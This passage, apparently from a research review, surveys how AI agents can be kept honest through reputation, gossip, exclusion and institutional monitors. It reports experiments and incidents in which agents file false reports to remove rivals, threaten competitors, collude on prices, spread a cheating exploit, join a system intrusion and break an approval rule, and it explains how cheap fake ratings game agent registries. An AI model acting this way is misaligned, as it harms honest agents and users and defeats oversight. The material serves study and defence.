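An ordinary model is not necessarily a competent judge. Choi and colleagues tested a version of debate in which a central agent read the other agents' responses and wrote the group's answer in each round. After two rounds, its answers were right 65.5 per cent of the time with Qwen and 60.9 per cent with Llama. A single agent working alone was right more often. On medical questions, however, the Qwen version did slightly better than a vote. This is only indirect evidence about debate before a judge, because the central agent ran on the same small model as the other agents, and those agents were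 not assigned opposing sides.

Adding more judges may not help if they can talk one another out of a correct ruling. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models debated which verdict to give on a set of problems. When the judges in one panel disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed the correct judge in 35 to 40 per cent of cases. Mixing different models did not solve this. The best mixed panel scored 84.5 per cent, while its strongest member scored 87.8 per cent alone.

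Moral disputes are harder still, because there is often no agreed answer to check a judge against. Researchers can at least test whether a model gives the same verdict when only the presentation changes. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, using 200 dilemmas and four leading models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In each conversation, a simulated user described a situation, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do.

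In 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model, reversing the order of the two reasons changed whether the model recommended the action. The second reason tended to carry more weight, but this effect was statistically significant only when the user gave the reasons in separate messages, as the two sides in a dispute normally would. Giving the reasons in one message instead of two also changed the recommendation in 10 to 24 per cent of cases.

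The researchers had picked dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so many verdicts may have been close. They also ran each conversation only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance. But chance would not consistently favour the later reason. A judge with this weakness would give the last speaker an advantage, much as in Becker and colleagues' debates. Presenting both cases in a single message, or judging each dispute twice, in opposite orders, should reduce this advantage.

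The models did better in other respects. They ignored irrelevant remarks about the weather and generally changed their advice when they learned something relevant. Three of the four leaned slightly, on average, towards the user's stated view. Claude did not do so significantly.

The two sides in a dispute also tell the story differently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' verdicts were fairly stable under superficial edits but highly sensitive to whose point of view a story was told from. Changing how the researchers asked for the verdict had an even larger effect.

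Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it fairer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral arguments using rewards the model generated itself. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of highly ambiguous cases, down from 14.3 per cent. But it became more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem. In a test that presented the same conflict from each party's perspective, it still sided with the narrator both times in 44.0 per cent of cases, compared with 45.3 per cent before training. If such a model judged a dispute between two sellers, it would often side with whichever one brought the complaint.

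## Do reputation and refusal to deal keep agents honest?

Agents that cannot settle a dispute by arguing can still refuse to deal with each other. A rival could stop trading information with the dishonest earphone seller and tell others why, so that they refuse too. An agent that refuses a favour usually gives up less than a player who punishes someone in the economists' games, because it keeps the resources the favour would have used. It may still lose something, such as a dishonest supplier's low prices.

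The threat of refusal works only if agents find out how others have behaved, judge that behaviour correctly and recognise an offender when it comes back.

### When helping strangers pays

Suppose agents meet at random, and one can give up 1 point so that the other gains 5. The two will probably never meet again, so the recipient is unlikely to be able to return the favour. Helping can still benefit the helper through indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those known to have helped others.

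Let c be the cost of helping, b the benefit to the recipient, and q the chance that an agent knows its partner's record. Suppose everyone helps unless they know that the partner never helps others. An agent that gives help once and receives it once ends with b − c. An agent that never helps pays nothing, but it receives b only from partners that don't know its record, so it averages (1 − q)b. Helping pays better if

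b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 5, a helper ends with 4 points and an agent that never helps averages 5(1 − q), where q is the probability that an agent knows its partner's record. Helping therefore leaves an agent better off if q is more than 20 per cent.

*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the payoffs from which this condition follows. With these payoffs, a lone helper among agents that never help loses c whenever it fails to recognise its partner, so the condition describes when helping can last but not how it starts.

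### Justified and unjustified refusals

The simplest reputation record, which theorists call image scoring, counts how often an agent has helped. But an agent that refuses to help a known cheat looks less helpful, and others may refuse to help it. It would do better to protect its score by helping the cheat, which weakens the threat of refusal. According to *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, image scoring is unstable because errors and agents that never help can undermine it. To judge whether a refusal was justified, agents also need to know how the refused party had behaved.

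Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) prove in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that, in large populations whose members meet at random, records that take both partners' actions into account can sustain a wider range of behaviour than records of an agent's own actions alone. Claude agents in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game likewise built up less cooperation without such information.

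Theorists have identified eight norms, known as the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable by labelling each agent good or bad. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, describe the rules that all eight share. Good agents help each other and keep their good labels by doing so. Any agent that refuses to help a good one gets a bad label, but a good agent can refuse to help a bad one and stay good. A bad agent can regain a good label by helping a good agent.

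The eight norms differ in how they treat a good agent that helps a bad one. The agent keeps its good reputation under four of them and loses it under the other four, including the norm described in *Stern-Judging*. On the advertising network, the stricter norms would penalise agents that kept trading with a known liar, much as a metanorm penalises those who fail to punish.

These norms can hold even when the group often misjudges agents. Glynatsi and colleagues' formulas imply that, under stern judging, a good reputation brings an agent one extra benefit of b. If the group's verdict is wrong with probability μ, an agent that helps a good partner gets a good reputation with probability 1 − μ, and one that refuses gets it with probability μ. Helping is the better choice if (1 − 2μ)b > c, where c is the cost of helping. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the norm holds as long as fewer than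 40 per cent of verdicts are wrong.

However, this calculation assumes that all agents share the same opinion of each agent, even when that opinion is wrong. If agents judge privately, one may refuse a partner it considers bad, and an onlooker that considers the partner good will count the refusal as an offence. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) cites a theoretical result that no cooperative norm is stable when agents' opinions of one another are statistically independent. Agents therefore need a way to align their opinions, such as gossip.

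### When exclusion deters cheating

Suppose a selling agent makes one deal a round and earns 10 from each honest deal. By taking the payment and delivering nothing, it would earn 40, a one-time gain of 30. After each round, it has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the market for another. If everyone refuses to deal with it after it cheats, it loses on average

10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.9³ + … = 90.

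This is more than 30, so the seller does better to stay honest. In general, exclusion deters if

G < vδ/(1 − δ),

where G is the one-time gain from cheating, v is what honest dealing earns per round, and δ is the chance of another round. A seller with only a 70 per cent chance of staying would lose about 23 and would do better to cheat.

The threat also weakens if news of the fraud doesn't reach everyone. If only a third of the seller's future partners hear about it and refuse to deal, the seller loses at most 30, and the fraud is still profitable. The seller could also build a good reputation through small deals and then cheat on one where it stands to gain more than 90. A good reputation therefore makes an agent safe to trust only when it would gain less by cheating than it would lose in future deals.

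### Gossip among agents

Wu and Silva tested how far gossip needs to travel among reinforcement learners. When an agent saw another behave well or badly, it adjusted its opinion of that agent, then averaged that opinion with those of agents within a set distance. Opinions stayed private when the distance was zero and were shared by the whole group when it was infinite. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma in groups that kept changing, and a game in which apples stopped growing back if the agents picked a field bare.

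How far gossip spread affected cooperation in both games. In the apple game, gossip also raised earnings and made the agents more peaceful and less likely to overharvest. But Wu and Silva made each agent's reputation part of its reward, so agents had a reason to protect it even if nobody refused to deal with them. Averaging opinions can also lead a group to agree on a wrong one.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested gossip among language-model agents whose prompts told them to maximise only their own payoff. Their system, ALIGN, works as follows in a donation game:

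1. The game pairs two agents that have never met. The donor decides whether to pay a cost to help the recipient, and nobody else sees the decision.
2. The recipient, as the witness, writes a message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. The message goes into a permanent public log.
3. The two agents switch roles and get new partners. Each new donor reads the log, consults its memory of its own past rounds, and reflects on what would pay best in the long run before deciding whether to help.

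An agent that helps gives up c now and can expect b in the next round, when it is the recipient. If a payoff in the next round is worth γ times as much as one now, helping can be worthwhile when γ ≥ c/b. This requires witnesses to give useful reports and donors to act on them. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the log and nobody helps. If agents know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to help in that round. An agent then loses nothing by refusing to help in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

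Zhu and colleagues ran the game with eight models and set γ to 0.99. The table shows how often donors helped when given a prompt stating that the game would continue indefinitely.

| | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
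| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

The three lowest figures with gossip are uncertain because they varied widely across the five runs. Each agent also made only four donor decisions per run, so the results depend more on how agents reasoned about a long future than on their experience of one. Gossip also raised payoffs in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, an investment game and a simulated market.

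When the prompt gave a fixed number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as the theory predicts. Some of the chat models helped anyway. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models help when it benefits them, rather than being inherently selfish as *Corrupted by Reasoning* had suggested. *SODE* (2026) also found that reasoning models responded more selectively to a partner's reputation than other models. But without information about reputation, its reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the others only 20 per cent. The reasoning models in ALIGN may have refused so consistently without gossip because their prompts emphasised self-interest.

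Next, the researchers added an agent that never helped and never gossiped. The others helped it far less than they helped each other, and those running on reasoning models criticised it in 92.2 per cent of encounters. Some agents also praised donors that had refused to help, or criticised donors that had helped, but cooperation mostly survived these false reports. That result is weaker evidence about deliberate abuse, because the false reports arose spontaneously and no group of agents coordinated them.

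The form of gossip also affected cooperation, which fell sharply for most models when witnesses could send only a 0 or a 1 with no agreed meaning. Several models still cooperated less than with full messages after the researchers told them that 1 was good and 0 was bad. In a written message, witnesses can explain why a donor refused, which agents need to know to excuse justified refusals.

ALIGN gives its agents a lot of help. The prompts include a statement that gossip may affect how others treat an agent and, in the main experiments, instructions for finding an equilibrium. Without those instructions, DeepSeek in reasoning mode and o4-mini still always helped, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi-K2 helped less. Agents must also write a message after every encounter, so none can leave the reporting to others. On eBay, where users choose whether to leave feedback, the founder had to urge them to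 post negative comments, apparently because they feared getting negative comments in return.

### Cutting violators off from a network

In ALIGN, everyone reads the same log. Without a shared log, agents on a network can pass a warning along the connections that an offender uses to find partners. In *Friends No More*, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer simulated this. They had in mind Gnutella, a file-sharing network where people could download files without sharing any.

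In each simulation, 100 agents played prisoner's dilemmas for 1,000 rounds, with the same payoffs as the two sellers in the opening table. To find a partner, an agent asked a neighbour for its neighbours, then asked one of those, and so on. Violators always cheated, while "meek" agents always cooperated and never reacted to cheating. Enforcers also cooperated, but when a violator cheated them, they blocked it, meaning they no longer played with it or introduced it to their neighbours. They also told every agent on the path that had led the violator to them, and any enforcers on that path blocked it too.

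Agents suffered fewer violations as the number of enforcers grew, although the enforcers could not always shut violators out completely. Blocking worked best in tree networks, where each agent connects to one parent and any number of children. Results were worse, and almost identical, in random networks and "small-world" networks, where most links are local and a few are long-distance.

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues do not settle why trees do better. A likely reason is that a tree has only one path between any two agents, so a single enforcer can cut a violator off from every agent beyond it. In other networks, the violator can reach those agents by another path. Having only one path would also make false accusations more harmful, because one misinformed enforcer could cut an honest agent off from much of the network.

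In the random and small-world networks, enforcers protected meek agents better if they also stopped recommending blocked agents to others. This made no clear difference in tree networks. When every law-abiding agent was an enforcer, recorded violations rose slightly, probably because violators could find only each other to cheat.

Violators in these simulations never changed their behaviour, so the results are about containment, not deterrence. Enforcers also lost nothing by blocking, and all gossip was true. In *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues consider agents that can learn to behave better. They point out that no single blocking period suits every agent, because a long block deprives the network of agents that a short one would have reformed, while a short block may not deter agents that gain a lot by cheating.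 They therefore let agents use reputation to set the penalty for offenders they have never met, much as the communities Ostrom studied fined repeat offenders more.

### Coming back under a new name

Agents in all these experiments kept their names. If the seller that gained 30 by cheating could return under a new name in the next round, at no cost, and find partners immediately, exclusion would not reduce its earnings. It could cheat in every round and earn 40 each time instead of 10.

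The other agents could respond by refusing to deal with any newcomer for a while. A three-round wait would cost the returning cheat about 24, which is too little to deter it, but a four-round wait would cost it about 31, which is just enough. Honest newcomers would have to wait too. A new seller would otherwise earn 100 on average before leaving the market, and waiting four rounds would reduce that by about 34.

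*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that a group cannot avoid this kind of loss entirely. In its model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma and can see the full history of every name. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and nobody gains by cheating. But a player who can get a new name for free can cheat, return as a newcomer and escape punishment. Players could deter this by threatening to stop cooperating for good after a single offence by anyone, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for the whole group.

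A more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes exploit them. A player who starts again under a new name must go through this again. Part of what newcomers lose goes to the established players, so this wastes less than refusing to deal with newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better. The group loses a share α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would bring, where α is the share of players replaced each round. That is about 5 per cent if a tenth of the players are new each round, and 11 per cent if a fifth are. A market where agents come and go quickly would therefore lose more from letting them change names easily.

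An entry fee could replace the dues. In the example above, it would have to exceed about 33 to deter the seller. But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor honest newcomers, so Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers instead. An intermediary certifies only one name per person in each community, without learning the name.

They explain the method with an envelope. The applicant puts a letter with a new name and a sheet of carbon paper inside, seals the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The applicant then takes out the letter and can use it to show that the name is certified. Encryption can do the same electronically. People could still use uncertified names, but others would have good reason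 to distrust them.

### What counts as the same agent?

A limit of one name per person doesn't carry over easily to AI agents. An owner can run a thousand copies of an agent, erase its memory, rename it or replace the model it runs on. An agent's record helps others predict what it will do, and it gives whoever controls the agent something to lose. Because the record has these two uses, the changes matter in different ways.

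If an agent keeps its name but its model is replaced, its record becomes a poor guide to its future behaviour. Erasing its memory may hardly change its behaviour if the model and instructions stay the same, but the agent will no longer know why others refuse to deal with it. If the agent takes a new name, others can't connect it to its record, so they can't use the record to predict its behaviour or to penalise it for past conduct.

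Reputation is a much stronger deterrent to fraud when copies of an agent share a record, because all of them lose business after a single fraud. If each copy has its own record, the owner can let one cheat and lose only that copy's reputation. But a shared record also means that a false accusation against one copy harms them all.

The threat of exclusion works best when it falls on an agent's owner, who chooses the model and its instructions and collects the profits. To predict the agent's behavior from its past conduct, others would also need to know when the model or instructions change. A certified name for each owner could serve both purposes if the record attached to it listed those changes.

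Owners may also be able to sell a name, which would let a buyer acquire a good record and use it to cheat. But Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name privately gives owners a reason to stay honest until they leave. Without that chance, owners who know they are about to leave lose nothing by cheating in their last deal.

### Reputation in agent marketplaces

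One large public system, ERC-8004, already lets owners trade agent identities. It is a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together, and it went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the owner can also change which file describes the agent and its services. Anyone may rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that owners had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

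*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Few of the 173,473 registered agents offered a service, and most of the ratings on two of the three blockchains came from reviewers who appeared to be coordinating.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
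| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. A company that sets up accounts for its customers could leave the same trace, so shared funding does not prove fraud. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automated rating than independent reviews. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain.

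The ban on rating one's own agent is easy to evade by opening another account, and a simple average is easy to move. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. Because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating, a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. A cap of 100 would help only a little. To raise an average of m over n ratings to a target τ, a cheat needs

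n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four more to reach 90. For the median agent on each blockchain, one was enough. On Base, that would cost $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times as much.

ERC-8004's specification warns against using the raw average and relies on other services to filter the ratings, for example by giving reviewers reputations of their own. Those reviewer reputations did not exist when Xiong and colleagues wrote, and they did not measure whether fake ratings had led anyone to pay a dishonest agent. Still, a rating that anyone can buy for a fraction of a cent carries little information about past conduct. In the condition q > c/b, q is the chance of knowing a partner's real record, and it may be close to zero even if every agent has a score.

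Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable payment or task. This would make fake ratings more expensive, but a cheat could still pay itself through a second account and then post a rating. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose AgentValve, a payment system in which agents set limits on how far they trust one another. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of trusting agents connects them and has enough unused trust to cover the payment. The payment ties up that much trust until the buyer reports on the deal. A good or neutral report frees the trust, and a bad one removes it permanently.

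Suppose honest agents have extended trust to a dishonest group through only two links, each with a limit of 10. The group may invent thousands of identities that vouch for one another, but payments to any of them must still pass through those two links, so honest buyers have at most 20 at risk. In simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within such limits. The system depends on a set of honest agents to provide the first links, and new sellers, even honest ones, must pay a fee to get one. A seller that has earned real trust can still cheat, up to the limit that others have given it.

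## Can enforcement be designed to withstand abuse?

If a fake rating costs a fraction of a cent, a false report to a platform may be free. It can also do more damage, because the platform may remove the accused agent. If a seller can get an honest rival removed by accusing it of lying, it can win customers more easily that way than by writing better posts.

Ye and Steinhardt tested whether language-model agents would use reports this way and compared five designs for handling them. Besides the marketing network and the fishing lake, they simulated a contest between chatbot services. Two services at a time answer the same request, five simulated users vote for the better answer, and the winner earns a point. The lake holds up to 3,000 fish, and each agent may catch up to 100 a round. If fewer than 100 fish remain, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. Simulations ran for up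 to 15 rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt designed half the agents in each population to comply with the norms and half not to. For the non-compliant half, they fine-tuned a model on bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. For the compliant half, they fine-tuned the same model on good advice and secure code instead. Neither kind of training was related to the three settings, and the researchers instructed all these agents to follow the norms and report violations.

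### False reports against rivals

At first, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. A separate model later read each agent's actions and private reasoning and judged whether it had broken a norm. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the badly trained agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the well-trained ones, and the platform removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. Some of the badly trained agents wrote down their motive. One reported a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also sent private messages that threatened rivals or asked one agent to report another.

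In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A marketing agent can gain votes when any competitor is removed, honest or not. A fishing agent loses most from those who overfish, so it has a reason to report them. Removing a moderate fisher would also leave more fish, but not as many as removing a heavy one.

The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Every fisher sees exactly what the others caught, which makes offenders easier to identify than among sellers, whose claims may be false. Luck is a less likely explanation. The judging model found violations by 55 per cent of the fishing agents and 56 per cent of the chatbots, so random accusations would have been about equally accurate in both settings.

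Ye and Steinhardt also created bad agents with prompts instead of fine-tuning. One prompt told agents to win at all costs, a second hinted that they could use the platform's enforcement to eliminate competitors, and a third explicitly told them to do so by filing reports. Even the first prompt produced far more false reports in fishing than fine-tuning had, and these reports removed most of the agents within three rounds. Agents that can see who is guilty can therefore still file false reports.

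The main results held when the researchers fine-tuned a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing setting, false reports also increased when they raised the number of bad training examples from 10,000 to 20,000. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

A false accusation can do harm even if no platform acts on it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task correctly, then falsely blamed their work for a later failure. The agents couldn't check the facts that would have settled the matter, but the reasons for the original work were still on file. Across 14 recent models, agents damaged their own correct work in up to 60 per cent of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding the evidence that supported the work. A rival might therefore get an honest seller to withdraw a true claim just by accusing the seller.

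### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt call the first design naive, because the platform removes every agent that anyone reports. Their other four designs add safeguards.

In the checked design, a small language model acts as verifier. It reads the norms, the reporter's reason and the accused's public actions from the last three rounds, and the platform removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation. This filters out many false reports, but the platform has to run the verifier for every report, and a reporter whose accusation fails can try again in the next round.

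The backfire design removes the reporter if the verifier rejects its report. This makes false reports risky, but it punishes an honest mistake as severely as a deliberate lie. The verifier also makes mistakes, so an agent can be removed for an accurate report.

The reputation-weighted design gives each agent a score for the reliability of its reports:

(α + v) / (α + β + v + f).

Here v is the number of its reports that the verifier has upheld, and f is the number it has rejected. Ye and Steinhardt set α to 2 and β to 1, so a newcomer starts with a score of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one.

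When an agent accuses another, the platform adds the accuser's score to a running total for the accused. It calls the verifier only when that total reaches 2/3. After the check, it updates the scores of everyone who contributed and resets the total to zero. A newcomer can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a record of false reports needs support from others or must repeat its accusation in later rounds.

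This rule is symmetric, meaning that a false report counts as much as a valid one. An agent can therefore compensate for its lies with true reports, which Ye and Steinhardt call laundering. One remedy is an asymmetric rule that multiplies f by a penalty factor, k. But an agent that keeps the same mix of true and false reports still settles at a stable score. The fifth design, the escalating one, makes each false report cost more than the last:

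(α + v) / (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

With a penalty factor of 3, the first false report adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. The table shows the score under each rule for an agent that has filed two valid reports and four false ones, and how many of its accusations the platform would need before checking a target that nobody else has accused.

| | Added for four false reports | Score | Accusations needed for a check | Score after a fifth false report |
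|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetric | 12 | 4/17 = 0.24 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Escalating | 30 | 4/35 = 0.11 | 6 | 0.08 |

Under all three rules, the agent's next accusation is too weak to trigger a check by itself. Under the symmetric rule, the agent could trigger one by repeating the accusation one round later. Under the escalating rule, it would have to accuse the same target in six rounds out of 15. But if a newcomer makes the same accusation, the platform checks it immediately, whatever the first agent's score.

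The differences grow over time. If the agent keeps filing two false reports for every valid one, its score approaches 0.33 under the symmetric rule, 0.14 under the asymmetric rule and zero under the escalating rule. An agent could keep its score at 2/3 or above while filing 100 false reports out of 300 under the symmetric rule, 42 under the asymmetric rule and only 9 under the escalating rule.

Escalation also penalizes honest agents heavily if they stay for a long time. The score of a reporter that is wrong only once in 20 reports would fall below 2/3 at about its sixth mistake, after some 120 reports, and then decline towards zero. This would rarely matter in a 15-round simulation, but a permanent network would probably have to let old mistakes expire.

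### Which design worked best?

Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each design removed during the simulation. The scores below combine these two shares. Removing agents at random would score 1. A score of 2 means that a design removed about twice as many violators as random removal would have while removing the same number of compliant agents. The best score in each row is in bold.

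| Setting and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | Reputation-weighted | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, told to win at all costs | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, given a hint to abuse enforcement | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
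| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win at all costs | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, given a hint to abuse enforcement | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
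| Fishing, given a hint to abuse enforcement | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No design was best in every setting. The escalating design came first in four settings and second in seven, and it never scored below 1.77. Backfire came first more often, but only where a prompt had encouraged agents to abuse enforcement. Such agents file so many false reports that they are soon removed. With fine-tuned chatbots, backfire did worse than random removal, because compliant agents were removed for honest mistakes and verifier errors. A platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect would be safer with the escalating design.

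The escalating design also used less of the verifier's time than the checked design in eight of the 12 settings, by up to 37 per cent. In one marketing setting, it used 71 per cent more.

Small differences in the table mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt tested different penalty factors with half as many random seeds, the same escalating design scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 with fine-tuned marketing agents. A penalty factor of 3 did best in six of the nine settings, and a factor of 1 did best in none.

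The agents also had little chance to learn that false reports would reduce their influence. Each round, they saw a list of banned agents, but not who had reported whom or which reports the verifier had upheld. The escalating design therefore probably worked by ignoring unreliable reporters, not by deterring them. Agents that could see their scores might report more carefully, or they might work out how many false reports they could make without losing too much influence.

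Agents also could not return under a new name. On an open network, an agent with a score of 0.11 could open a new account and start again at 2/3, high enough for the new account's first accusation to trigger a check. Starting newcomers at a lower score would reduce this advantage but make the platform slower to act on honest newcomers' reports. Friedman and Resnick's argument about easily replaced pseudonyms applies to accusers as well as cheats.

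### The case for an institution above the agents

All five designs also depend on agents to report violations. In the chatbot setting, Ye and Steinhardt had to add a reminder to consider reporting, because the compliant agents missed obvious violations in early trials.

Two incidents from 2026 show how voluntary reporting can fail outside such simulations. Import AI (2026) describes a group of Google DeepMind mathematics agents, some of which found a way to cheat. About 24 per cent of the group refused to join in, and they warned others, filed bug reports or boycotted the work. The exploit still spread through the group's shared library within 27 minutes, before most of the agents had noticed it. In the other incident, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*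 finds no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop it.

Agents have even less reason to report a violation that benefits them all. In the opening example of two sellers, joint lying remained an equilibrium because two liars might never report each other. Suppose an outside monitor fines every liar 3, whether or not anyone complains. Two liars then end with 1 − 3 = −2 each, and either could get 0 by switching to honesty alone. Honesty is now the better choice whatever the other seller does. If the monitor catches only some lies, it must catch more than two-thirds of them, because the expected fine must exceed the 2 that a lone liar gains.

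In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose building such a monitor into the systems that agents run on. They argue that developers can't rely on values instilled in training, because a capable agent may override those values when they conflict with its goals. They recommend that developers instead change what the agent gains from each action, which they argue works whatever its goals are, as long as it responds to the penalties.

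The proposal centres on a governance graph, a public map of the statuses an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In one version, an agent starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended as violations accumulate. It can also return to active, for example after a period of good conduct. A machine-readable document called the manifest sets out who must do what, under which conditions, and what happens if they don't. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in public records, and another, the Controller, applies the penalties that the manifest allows and logs each one. The graduated penalties and the routes back to active status resemble those in the communities that Ostrom studied.

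Pierucci and colleagues argue that this makes a large group easier to verify. Agents that behave well alone may behave badly together, so a developer who inspects the agents themselves would have to check every pair, or 4,950 pairs for a hundred agents. The governance graph needs checking only once, and after that the institution only has to track each agent's standing.

Setting the penalty is harder than this argument implies. To know whether a penalty is large enough, the designer must know what agents could gain by breaking the rule, and that can depend on how many agents there are and what they can do together. The paper's proof shows that no agent would gain by breaking the rule alone if the penalty exceeds the largest gain from doing so. The proof doesn't cover groups that break the rule together, although collusion is one of the paper's main concerns.

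### Testing the governance graph

A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on collusion. It simulates markets in which two firms each decide how much of two goods to produce, and prices fall as output rises. The firms can raise their profits by dividing the goods so that each has one almost to itself, and neither would then want to report the other.

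The researchers compared markets with no rule, markets where the prompt prohibited collusion, and markets with a governance graph. Here the Oracle was a simple program that measured how concentrated each market was, how far each firm specialised and whether the firms moved in step. Fines rose from 35 to 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit. Each condition had 90 runs, which paired three models with themselves and with one another.

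| | No rule | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph reduced collusion in all six model pairings. The prohibition made little difference overall, and collusion among GPT-5 Mini agents was worse with it than with no rule. The threat of fines alone was not enough, since the institution issued 427 fines and acted in 81 of the 90 runs.

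However, the measure of success favours the institution, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues judged collusion by concentration and specialisation, which the Oracle also monitored. Firms could have learned to produce both goods while keeping prices high. Profits fell, but the fines may account for some of that. Firms under the governance graph also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover it, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds and that a market of two firms is a narrow test.

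Written rules can work when agents lose little by obeying them. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent decided who should process a confidential file. Choosing an outside specialist earned a higher payoff than choosing one in-house, but the outside specialist could not receive the file without approval. Agents broke this rule in 46 of 384 runs when nobody told them about it, and in none when a detailed prompt explained it. But they had little to gain by breaking it, since the payoff was 10, compared with 9 for asking for approval. The firms in the simulated markets had to give up much more to obey.

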